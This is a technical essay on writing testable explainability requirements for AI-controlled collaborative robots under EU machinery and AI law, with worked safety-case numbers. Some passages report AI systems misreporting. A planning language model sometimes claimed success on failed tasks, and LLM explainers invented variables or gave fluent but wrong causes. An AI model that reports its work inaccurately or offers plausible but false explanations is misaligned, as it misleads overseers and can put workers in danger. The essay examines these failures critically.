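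Official guidance may settle whether a frozen VLA counts as self-evolving. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission plans to publish its guide to the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026. In May 2026, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) listed sheet 00.513, on the two Part A entries. A manufacturer should ask its notified body how it applies that sheet. Until the question is settled, it would be prudent to treat a frozen VLA as self-evolving wherever the safety case relies on the model.

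### How the Digital Omnibus changed the plan

Machinery was also going to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. The act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex. For products in Section B, EU lawmakers put equivalent requirements into the law for each sector.

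In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The change took effect on 27 July. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

Three of the articles that no longer apply directly to machinery concern explanation and records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the factory, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any technical means the system has of providing information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They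 must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

For the handover arm, these articles would have gone further than the Machinery Regulation's brief reference to "why". The factory would have received information for interpreting the arm's output, and someone there would have needed the means to oversee the arm. But the AI Act doesn't set a measurable level of explanation quality either, so the manufacturer and the assessor have to decide what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

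The Commission must now add these protections to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 to 14, and its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

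The undefined phrase "self-evolving" could also affect whether the delegated acts apply to a robot. They will cover AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and that classification depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen VLA falls outside Part A and nothing else triggers such an assessment, the new rules may not apply to it.

### The case for the change and the unions' objection

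Machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the AI Act's directly applicable regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains the case for this change with devices such as an automatic anti-collision system. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could both have applied to such a device, and a manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under the first and the complete machine under the second. Industry wanted a much broader exemption. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Parliament's negotiators sought to exempt every regulated product sector, and Germany's chancellor lobbied for industry's position.

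The overlap was probably smaller than this argument implies. For products in Section A, the AI Act requires manufacturers to follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law and to include the AI requirements in that assessment. They would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions and requirements, a real burden that clearer guidance might have reduced.

Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. No warning explains the failure, and the driver and safety representative have no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation warns of a two-year limbo and argues that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. It also claims that the Machinery Regulation contains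 no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

That last claim is too strong if it means that machinery law has no requirements on explanation and records, because sections 1.1.6 and 1.2.1 contain some. It is more accurate for data governance, bias and quality management. The two years of uncertainty are also less damaging than they sound, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all regulated products to the same date, 2 August 2028. But those rules will then apply automatically in the other sectors, whereas for machinery the result depends on the Commission finishing its work on time and leaving nothing out. The forklift example is also sound. Even if section 1.2.1 covers the brake's software and the manufacturer keeps a year of decision data, the section gives the driver no right to see it.

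### Standards and regulators' guidance

Standards are voluntary, but if the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group heard that the Commission was still preparing its first decision citing standards under the new regulation.

ISO 10218:2025 covers matters such as stopping, speed, force and the reliability of safety functions, and contains little about explanation. A protective stop has a performance level, but there is no comparable grade for how well people understand the model that made the stop necessary.

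ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technologies by how far existing functional-safety methods can cover them, and discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect trust in a system. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC started work on a successor, TS 22440, which is intended to include requirements. The final version may not be out yet, so its status is worth checking before citing it in a safety case. ISO/IEC TS 6254, which is specifically about explainability, sets out what different groups of people may want from an explanation and describes methods for meeting those aims, but it sets no threshold for judging whether an explanation is good enough.

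IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to providing a scale. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At higher levels, a user can ask the system why it just acted as it did, or what it would do in a given situation. The standard is unusually testable because an assessor can check whether these features exist. However, the levels grade what information the system offers, so a robot arm with a "why?" button could reach a respectable level even if many of its answers were wrong. The standard's definition of transparency does call for honest information.

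UK regulators have shown interest in explanations but have set no threshold for them. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler et al., 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and aviation. Participants wanted users to be able to understand AI decisions, and they wanted documents that describe a robot's decision-making to the people it affects. They also wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety systems are independent, which may matter more for the handover arm than any explanation.

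Adelard's report says operators can challenge an AI system's output only if its interface lets them ask about its reasoning, its data and how it presents its results. It also warns that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take the blame for failures that nobody could have explained to them. At the handover bench, a safety case might rely on the worker to notice a bad handover, but she would have only about a second to do so, and a query screen wouldn't help her in that time.

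Aviation has the most developed approach, though its guidance isn't binding. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operation. For users, EASA asks applicants to decide which outputs need explaining, how much detail to give and when, and to ensure that the explanations are valid. Machinery law doesn't cover the timing or validity of explanations. EASA also asks for recorded data that can be used to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, but it leaves applicants to propose their own criteria.

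None of these laws, standards or guidance documents sets a measurable requirement for explanation quality. They do not specify a minimum share of explanations that must match the real cause of a movement, or how to measure this. The manufacturer has to propose its own criterion, and the assessor has to judge whether it is strict enough.

| Source | Audience | What to explain or record | Legal force |
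|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6 | Operators | Planned actions, such as what the machine will do and why | Binding on manufacturers of self-evolving machinery, where relevant, from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, decision data | National authorities, on request | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, for one year | Binding for self-evolving machinery from the same date |
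| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, software log | National authorities, on request | Interventions and safety-software versions, for five years after upload | Binding for control systems generally from the same date |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | Event logs, information for interpreting output, means of oversight | Not directly applicable to machinery; the Commission must carry them over by 2 August 2028 |
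| ISO 10218:2025 | Robot makers and integrators | No graded requirement for explaining a model's choices | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety engineers | Transparency and explainability, as properties to consider | Informative only |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Developers and other stakeholders | Aims and methods of explanation | Voluntary |
| IEEE 7001 | Users, bystanders, certifiers, investigators and others | Information and features graded from 0 to 5 for each group | Voluntary |
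| Adelard | UK nuclear regulator | Means for operators to query the AI's reasoning and data | Advice |
| EASA concept paper | Aviation applicants | Valid, timely explanations for users; data for later analysis | Non-binding guidance, aviation only |

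## Writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

No test result could show that the handover arm had failed the criterion "The model shall be explainable", which is the obvious first draft for a manufacturer writing its own.

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at the lorry maker Daimler Truck, practitioners tried three techniques for writing explainability requirements and struggled with all three to make the requirements precise enough to test. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, surveyed 20 practitioners and drew up ten properties of a well-written requirement. The two that matter most for a safety case are verifiability and completeness. A requirement is verifiable if an objective test can show whether the system meets it, and complete if it states who acts, what triggers the explanation, what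 the system does and what should result. One of the lowest-rated examples in their trials had neither property. It asked a mathematics app to explain its interface so that it would be "easier to understand", without specifying which parts confused people, when the explanation should appear or how anyone would check that it worked.

A well-worded requirement can also call for the wrong explanation, and checking the wording won't reveal this. One remedy is to show people realistic situations and ask what they would want to know. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team on nuclear sites, which did this with 16 people. Asking workers only whether they would like an explanation is less informative. Obaidi and colleagues warn that people tend to say yes because the drawbacks don't occur to them.

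*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) provides a useful template. It defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand a particular thing, in a given context and for a given goal. The explanation should also be correct and measurably improve understanding, and the system should be able to give it before, during or after the event. To count as correct, it must follow from "provably correct" models of the system, which is a very strict standard. That may be feasible for a simple controller if its designers have such a model. Nobody has one for a VLA, so under this definition a VLA could never explain anything. A workable substitute is a limit on how often the explanation may be wrong, with a test that measures the error rate.

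### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline for the part of a safety case that concerns understanding the model. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The writer specifies which model or component this means, what kind of interpretability it needs, and the context. Three claims then support the top one:

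- Right method: the method provides the kind of understanding that the top claim promises, and it is faithful enough to what the model does.
- Right context: the explanation is available at the right time, in the right setting and to the right audience.
- Right format: the audience can understand the explanation and use it.

All three conditions have to hold. An accurate analysis on an engineer's laptop is in the wrong setting for the worker at the bench. A heat map of the camera image might reach her in time but be in the wrong format.

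Ward and Habli also distinguish global interpretability, which concerns how the model behaves in general, from local interpretability, which concerns a single decision. They expect the safety case to go through several versions as the model develops, and the need for interpretability changes with each version. The last column of this table applies their scheme to the handover arm.

| Version of the safety case | Stage of development | Interpretability need | Question for the handover arm |
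|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Managing the data | Global or local: find weaknesses in the data | Do the demonstrations show knives lying only one way round? |
| Interim 1 | Training the model | Global: help to design the model | Does the model use the wrist camera when it chooses a grip? |
| Interim 2 | Verifying the model | Global or local: find weaknesses in the model | Which scenes make it offer the blade? |
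| Operational | Using the model | Local: understand decisions | Why did it stop just now? |

One worked example is a DeepMind system that looks for disease in scans of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues in the eye. A second network uses that map to produce a diagnosis, a referral and its confidence in each. Clinicians normally work in the same order, from tissues to diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic and examine the map alongside every diagnosis. Neither network is interpretable by itself, but the claim is that the system as a whole is transparent to retinal clinicians, in the clinic, at the time of each diagnosis.

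Ward and Habli call this method faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's logic itself. This is true of which information the second network can use. If it receives only the map, its diagnosis can't depend on a smudge in the scan that the map leaves out. But the map doesn't show how the second network weighs one tissue against another, so a clinician could agree with every boundary on it and still not know why the system recommended an urgent referral.

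The evidence in the example consists of the map and the structure of the system, with no measurement of how often clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis with the map's help. The pattern leaves its user to make that measurement and to set numerical thresholds for "sufficiently interpretable" and "suitably faithful", which are otherwise matters of judgement. Ward and Habli intend the pattern as a basis for developing requirements, and it works well as a checklist for that purpose.

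### Predicting harm and investigating it

A safety engineer may want to understand a model to predict and prevent harmful actions, or to find out what went wrong after one. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance published by the University of York, that projects differ in which they need. One project may have to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another may give priority to prediction because no accident is acceptable.

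The severity of the hazard should decide whether an explanation after the failure is enough. If the arm sometimes drops a light plastic clip, the factory can investigate the first few cases and fix the cause, but if it might push a blade into someone's palm, even an excellent explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent the injury.

Prediction and diagnosis also need different evidence. Prediction requires an account that covers scenes that haven't happened yet, and a hundred correct explanations of past handovers may not show what the arm will do with a new knife. Diagnosis concerns one event and depends on a good record of it. However, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers investigating a failure must also establish the other circumstances in which it would occur. For example, an investigator who traces an injury to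 sun glare on the wrist camera must also find out which other benches get the same glare.

### Explanations for an authority and for an operator

Delseny and colleagues, who come mostly from the aviation, rail and car industries, distinguish explanations that give a certifying authority confidence in a system from explanations that help an operator control it. The authority needs precise explanations and evidence that they are correct. In 2021 they found no guarantee that anyone could produce such explanations for machine-learning models, and no concrete methods for showing that the explanations were correct. Later sections examine how far that has changed.

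What an operator needs depends on how autonomous the system is. A fully autonomous system has no operator, so explanations are mainly used to investigate failures. If the system can hand over control, the operator needs to know the current situation, the problem the system couldn't solve, and the available actions. Delseny and colleagues argue that explaining the model's internal logic is unnecessary here and may even slow the operator down. When a person supervises the system continuously, the most important factor is how much time they have. A doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis needs the reasons for it. A driver has less time and needs to see at once what the car has decided and which object on the road prompted it.

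The worker at the bench is most like the driver, but she has less control because she can only keep her hand back, not steer the arm. The assessor is more like the certifying authority and needs to know how reliable the worker's signal is over thousands of handovers.

### Three requirements for the handover arm

The requirements below cover one need each for the engineer, the worker and the investigator. The engineer's requirement applies only if the knife has no locked cover. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would set its own from its hazard analysis and measurements.

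| | Engineer | Worker | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features of the scene decide which end of the knife the arm offers? | Will the arm stay still if I reach in now? | What made the arm move this way instead of a harmless way? |
| Deadline | Before each new version of the model goes into use | The signal changes from "Take it" to "Wait" at least 1.5 seconds before the arm moves | Recording within one hour, cause within five working days |
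| Permitted error | Blade first in at most 1 in 2,000 handovers where the engineer predicted handle first; at most 5 of 50 paired scenes predicted wrongly | A late or missing warning in at most 1 in 5,000 handovers | In 20 staged incidents, no wrong cause and at most 4 undetermined; replayed path within 5 mm of the recorded one |
| Test | 6,000 knife handovers, none blade first; then 50 pairs of scenes that differ in one feature | Signal and movement logs from 15,000 handovers, with no late warning; then a trial with 59 workers | A tester plants a cause and does not reveal it to the investigators |

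The engineer derives the error limit from the tolerable number of injuries. Suppose the worker asks for the knife 1,000 times a year, and the hazard analysis tolerates one cut every 20 years, or one in 20,000 handovers. If she notices and avoids a badly presented blade nine times out of ten, the limit is one blade-first handover in 2,000. When n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the arm meets the limit therefore takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours at one a minute. An assessor should question the assumption that the worker avoids nine bad handovers in ten, because without it the test grows to 60,000 handovers, and fitting a blade cover may be more practical.

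Those 6,000 handovers would support the safety claim without any explanation, as long as they resemble the real job and nothing at the bench changes. The paired scenes test the explanation. If the engineer believes that the VLA responds to the shine of the blade, the tester swaps in a matt blade, and the engineer has to predict the result before the arm moves. At least half of the pairs should include a scene where the arm offers the blade, because otherwise the engineer could pass by predicting "handle" every time. The limit of 5 wrong pairs in 50 is harder to derive from the hazard analysis, and should be stricter if the engineer wants to extend the claim far beyond the tested scenes.

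The deadline for signalling the worker depends on how quickly she reacts. Say she takes 0.5 seconds to notice the signal, 0.5 seconds to read a word or two and decide, and 0.5 seconds to withdraw her hand. The factory should measure these times at the bench and use the slow end of the range, not the average. The error limit in the hazard analysis is ten surprises in an assumed 50,000 handovers a year, or 1 in 5,000. This limit is acceptable for blunt items because force limits should keep an unexpected touch below the level of injury. It would be much lower for an uncovered knife in the gripper. In the trial, 59 workers wear their usual gloves and hearing protection, and each must have both hands out of the arm's path when it moves. If all 59 succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar workers would.

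This requirement may also require a design change. If the VLA plans only half a second of movement at a time, it has no settled plan to announce 1.5 seconds ahead, so other software must hold the arm still until the warning time has passed. The worker may also want a reason for the movement, but the reason can wait until the arm is at rest. In a survey about a robot doing kitchen chores, people wanted explanations in surprising situations and preferred concise ones that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*).

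The investigator's numbers depend on what the factory can tolerate after an injury. A recording of the last 30 seconds would cover a handover that takes at most 25 seconds. Five working days might be as long as the factory can run its other arms slowly and without knives. The 5 mm limit is half the smallest clearance that the hazard analysis counts as safe. To replay a movement to within 5 mm, the recorder has to keep the camera images, the instruction, the model version and, for a flow-matching model, the random starting noise. EASA expects recording to start no later than the AI system does and to continue until the system stops.

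To stage an incident, a tester might shine a lamp into a camera or make it drop frames. The requirement permits some "undetermined" results but no wrong ones, because a wrong cause leads to the wrong repair and returns a dangerous arm to service. Even a perfect score on 20 incidents is compatible with a true error rate of about 14%, so the factory shouldn't restart the arm based on the diagnosis alone. The factory can add real near misses to the sample. Kube and colleagues' industrial criteria include an automatic explanation of every detected error, anomaly or failed safeguard, whether or not anyone was hurt.

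### Common faults

The requirement "The robot shall explain its actions clearly" does not specify who must be able to understand the explanation, so a supplier could claim to meet it with a technical plot that only its own developers can read.

The requirement "The screen shall state the reason for each movement" specifies where and when an explanation must appear but not how accurate it must be, so a screen that always showed "moving to assist you" would comply.

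The requirement "At least 80% of workers shall rate the explanations as helpful" has a flaw that is easier to miss because the requirement can be tested. Workers can rate how convincing a message sounds, but they usually can't tell whether it is true. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that, for a service robot meant to give users a good experience, a plausible explanation that the user will accept may be better than the true one. That may be harmless when the robot is explaining why it took the long way round a building, but at the bench a plausible but false message could persuade a worker to put her hand next to a blade. Satisfaction is still worth measuring as a secondary result, since people tend to ignore signals that annoy them.

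The deadline for an explanation should be set by counting back from the moment the worker has to act. A requirement such as "The system shall display an explanation within 0.2 seconds of starting to move" only limits when the text appears. If the explanation is 12 words long and the worker reads four words a second, she could finish as late as 3.2 seconds after the arm starts moving, and by then it may already have reached her hand. EASA makes a related point that in time-critical situations, a lengthy explanation is ineffective if the user can't absorb it. If there is too little time to read a sentence, the requirement should specify a light or a sound.

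## Designing the robot so that its reasons can be read

Some explainability requirements are easier to meet by changing the robot than by studying its model. An investigator can read in a log that a written rule stopped the arm, but may never be sure why the VLA made a decision. Researchers call a system inherently interpretable when a person can follow the steps that lead to its output, and call an explanation post hoc when a separate method produces it afterwards for an opaque model. Most robots mix readable and opaque parts, so the designer mainly has to choose which decisions to move into the readable parts.

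### Plans and code that someone can check

Engineers can limit a language model to planning by writing a fixed set of skills, ordinary functions such as "grab" and "place", and letting the model only arrange calls to them. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a simulated robot with an arm on a wheeled base in a two-room home. The model had tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing, and a scratchpad for its plans. Each tool checks its own conditions. For example, the grab tool reports a failure if the object doesn't exist or is out of reach, or if the robot is already holding something.

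When the model ended a task, it also wrote a report on whether it had succeeded, and the software stored the report in a memory that the model could search during later tasks. Shaji and colleagues found that the model sometimes reported success when the task had failed. A false report could cause errors in later plans that draw on it. The tools' status messages are better evidence, but they cover only the conditions that a programmer thought to check.

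For the handover arm, a plan might have five steps: find the knife, grip it at the blade end, move to the handover point, wait for a pull, and release. Software can reject any plan that grips the knife anywhere but the blade end, or that releases an item before the pull, even without an explanation of why the model wrote the plan.

The graph-based planner by Taheri and colleagues has nine skills, and a simulator rejects any physically impossible step, such as grabbing an object when the robot's hands are full. A language model then judges the plan against safety rules, and the system commits only to a plan that passes. The team tested it on 97 household instructions, most of which mixed harmless steps with a harmful one. It handled 81 correctly, usually by doing the harmless part and leaving out the harmful step, and none of the other 16 led to the harmful outcome. It also completed all 40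 instructions that were entirely safe.

However, a checker can let harmful plans through if its rules are wrong. The team traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard, an earlier checker, to a faulty rule that a language model had written. In one case, following the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and the model wrote a rule that forbade the robot to switch the oven off. A person reading that rule would probably have spotted the mistake, which is an advantage of writing rules in a readable form.

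Simpler checks can catch objects that the model has made up. In *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025), a language model writes "action recipes", and software checks them against the robot's knowledge base of objects and terms. If a recipe mentions anything else, the system discards it and prompts the model again. Out of 100 attempts at each task, 97 recipes were usable for looking at the objects on a dining table, but only 73 for cleaning it. A recipe can pass this check and still be dangerous, for instance if it has the robot fetch a knife when the worker wanted the screwdriver.

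A plan doesn't show why the model chose it. Suppose the worker asks for "something to clean up this edge" and the model plans to fetch the knife. Before the arm moves, she or a checker can see from the plan which item is coming and how the arm will hold it. But the model may have chosen the knife because of the word "edge", because the knife was nearest, or because similar requests in its training data involved knives. The engineer can't tell which from the plan, so he can't predict what the arm would fetch if the worker asked for "something to clean up this bottle". The scratchpad might contain a reason, but the model wrote that too, so it also needs checking.

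Code is more explicit than a plan because it includes conditions and numbers. A program might release the bracket when the pull exceeds 5 newtons, and an engineer can test whether 5 is a sensible threshold. But the program doesn't show where the number came from. An assessor would have the same question about a human programmer's code, but could ask the programmer.

Plans and code are informative only until the robot runs an opaque skill, because a VLA that carries out the "grip" step may not do what the plan specifies.

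### Explanations from the safety controller's decision trace

When a collaborative robot stops suddenly, the cause is often a rule in its safety controller, and the controller can record which one. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses that record to answer questions from the people nearby. Its example is a mobile robot that carries steel beams across a construction site, among workers and a forklift.

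At each time step t, the software maintains a safety state

Sₜ = ⟨Hₜ, Rₜ, Eₜ, P⟩

where H describes the person (such as position and direction of movement), R the robot (such as speed and load) and E the surroundings (such as anything blocking the view). P holds the safety parameters, which stay fixed. The controller compares the state with its constraints. If the worker is closer than the minimum distance, the robot stops. If the perception software's confidence in what it can see falls below a minimum, the robot pauses. When several constraints are active at once, a fixed priority order decides between them. The software then saves a decision trace,

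Dₜ = {Sₜ, uₜ, Cₜ}

where C is the set of active constraints and u is the resulting action.

In the paper's examples, the minimum distance is 1.5 m and the minimum visibility is 0.60. Suppose a worker stands 1.3 m away and the forklift blocks part of the view, reducing visibility to 0.52. Both constraints are active, and the robot stops, assuming that "stop" has priority over "pause". The worker can then ask three types of question.

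| Question | What the software does | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you stop? | Looks up the active constraints in Cₜ | You are 1.3 m away, inside the 1.5 m zone |
| Why didn't you continue lifting? | Tests the alternative action against the parameters in P | Lifting would break both the distance limit and the visibility limit |
| What if I step back? | Builds a hypothetical state with the worker at 1.8 m and recomputes the constraints with P unchanged | The distance limit would clear, but I would still pause, because 0.52 is below 0.60 |

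The "what if" answer is the most useful of the three to the worker because she learns from it that stepping back won't be enough. Since P doesn't change, nothing she says to the robot will reduce the safety distance.

The "why" answer is almost guaranteed to match the controller's reason for stopping, because it gives the constraint that triggered the stop. It can still be wrong about the world if the perception software underestimates visibility, since the trace will then contain the same wrong value. In the paper's sample dialogue, the robot also confirms that the forklift caused the problem. The visibility constraint doesn't include a cause, so that answer needs a reliable record of what was blocking the camera, and the paper doesn't explain how the software would determine this.

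The paper's table of rules makes the robot pause when visibility is too low, but in the example with 0.52 the robot slows down. In the sample dialogue, the robot offers to follow the worker if she stays within one metre of it, well inside the 1.5 m zone. Guided operation may have its own distance limit, but the paper doesn't give one. A manufacturer would have to resolve these conflicts before using the robot's answers in a safety case, because a worker who has learned to stay 1.5 m away would hear that one metre is fine.

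The framework is at an early stage. It uses hand-written rules, and Xu and colleagues have demonstrated it on a simulated trace but haven't tested it with users.

A more basic limitation for a robot with a generative model is that the trace explains why the controller stopped the arm, but not why the model generated the movement. If the VLA swings the knife past the worker's shoulder and the controller intervenes, the recorded reason is that she was too close. The rejected movement may not even be in the record, because the paper uses u both for the action that the task software proposes and for the one that the controller finally selects, and the trace has room for only one. Adding a separate entry for the proposed action would be a simple improvement that would let an engineer collect every case where the controller overrode the model to protect the worker, and look for patterns.

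The trace also records nothing if the arm offers the blade slowly and at a permitted distance, because no constraint is active and Cₜ is empty.

### Grasps with a concept check

To explain which end of a knife the arm offers, the system needs some representation of the tool. In *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a representation into a collaborative robot that hands over workshop tools.

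In their system, a detector called YOLOv5 finds the tools in a camera image and draws a box around each. A second network, which also receives depth data, rates every pixel in the box as a possible place to grip and predicts the angle and width of the grip. This network is "generative" because it generates grips, but it is far smaller and simpler than a VLA. The team added a concept layer to it, which extracts features from the image and correlates them with the eight types of tool. The presence or absence of a concept then rules out some grips, and the system is supposed to turn the tool to a safer position for the worker.

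The team photographed tools on its own workbench, from above and from the side, to train the detector. For grasping, it used the Jacquard dataset, which pairs images of everyday objects with grips that succeeded in simulation. The detector scored 0.96 on a standard scale from 0 to 1, and 0.92 for knives, which were harder to see because they reflected light against a silver surface. A real UR5e arm then picked up tools in 81.4% of 70 attempts. That figure excludes attempts that failed because the detector did, so the whole system's success rate was presumably lower.

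These results show that the arm can pick up tools, but not that the concept check made handovers safer, because the paper doesn't compare handovers with and without the check or report how often a tool arrived handle first. The concepts also may not capture danger. The knife, file and screwdriver activated similar features, so the layer may have responded to long, thin shapes rather than sharp edges. Testing the blunt plastic copy of a knife suggested earlier for twin tests would help show which it responded to.

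Farhad and colleagues point out that confusing a knife with a file doesn't affect grasping much, since the network generates a grip for whatever is in the box. The confusion could still be unsafe, because a grip that suits a file could leave a knife pointing at the worker's palm. Farhad and colleagues also note that engineers can add the concept layer to a trained network by freezing its original weights. The layer then describes features that the network learned without it, which is closer to post-hoc explanation. Only the filter remains readable by design, since a person can check which concept removed which grips.

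### Language models that narrate the log

It usually takes less work to leave the robot as it is and have a language model describe its logs afterwards. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that does this with data from real robots, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods and helped people recover from robot failures more efficiently. Narration suits this use because an engineer who reads "the gripper closed before it reached the cup" can check that point in the log. Accepting the model's explanation of why it happened is riskier.

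The best measured error rates come from *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025). A behaviour tree is a common way to organise a robot's decisions. Software runs through its branches in a fixed order, checking conditions and starting actions, and each step returns success, failure or "still running". Love and colleagues simulated a robot that gives memory exercises to a person and decides whether to repeat a sequence, move on or stop. To create cases with a known cause, they changed one attribute of the simulated person, such as attention or frustration, and found the first point where the robot behaved differently. They then tested whether the explanation method could explain the difference.

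Their method searches a causal model of the tree and the person for changes that would have reversed the decision. They compared it with two language models that received the same information, including the full record of states. One version of the prompt asked for a single reason and the other allowed several.

| Method | Explanations that included the changed attribute | Runs that named a variable that doesn't exist | Mean time |
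|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% (196 runs) | None | 0.5 s |
| Phi-4, single reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, single reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. The search returned about ten reasons on average and as many as 37, so it had more chances to include the right one. When Love and colleagues counted any causally valid reason as correct, the larger model reached 59%. Some of the variables the models invented were close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Both models were small enough to run on one computer, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

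The search had an advantage because its causal model matched the rules of the simulation and the robot behaved deterministically. The search can miss the true cause when the causal model lacks a link. Even so, an error rate of around 40% in the best case is far too high for an incident report, and these results give no reason to treat fluent text as a sign of accuracy.

A stronger model can't recover a reason that isn't in the log. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated rescue robot that either clears rubble as soon as it finds it or explores every room first. Sometimes both strategies lead to the same move. In 20 such cases where the robot was exploring first, GPT-4 never identified the strategy from the observed states and actions, because it assumed that a rescue robot would go for the rubble. The team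 then trained a decision tree to imitate the robot and gave GPT-4 the branch that applied to each move. GPT-4 then identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases, but the robot's exact goal in only 7. The study also found no significant relation between the false statements in the explanations and those that its 29 participants flagged.

A VLA's log has the same gap. It may contain the images, the instruction and the movement, but two models could produce the same movement from the same inputs for quite different reasons.

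A safer way to use a language model is to let it choose only the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) store facts about a shared task in an ontology, a formal database of concepts and relations. A person and a robot inspect the cases of computer drives together, and software compares each run with previous ones by cost, duration and number of steps. The software calls a value typical if it falls within the narrowest range that contains a set share of past runs, and a run typical if all its values are. A language model then turns the retrieved facts into an explanation. These explanations were shorter and easier to read than the database's own text and similar in meaning. Similarity of meaning is a weak test for safety messages, because "the arm will not move" and "the arm will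 now move" share almost every word. A typical run may also be unsafe, since "typical" here only means common.

### The case against opaque models, and the reply

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for readable designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

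Rudin also argues that an explanation can predict a model's output perfectly and still give the wrong reason. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists approximated it with a simpler model that used race and concluded that COMPAS used race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An engineer could make the same mistake about the arm by attributing a movement to the knife's sharpness when it depends on the knife's length.

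She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She later proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of most high-stakes decisions.

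The main reply is that performance also protects people. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) considers a medical version of this argument, that doctors already prescribe effective drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. The paper rejects the comparison with drugs but accepts that some readable models perform worse, and recommends deciding case by case. For a robot, suppose a readable detector misses a worker's hand once in 1,000 reaches and an opaque one misses it once in 10,000. If nothing else prevents contact, the readable detector leads to ten times as many accidents, even if each one can be clearly explained.

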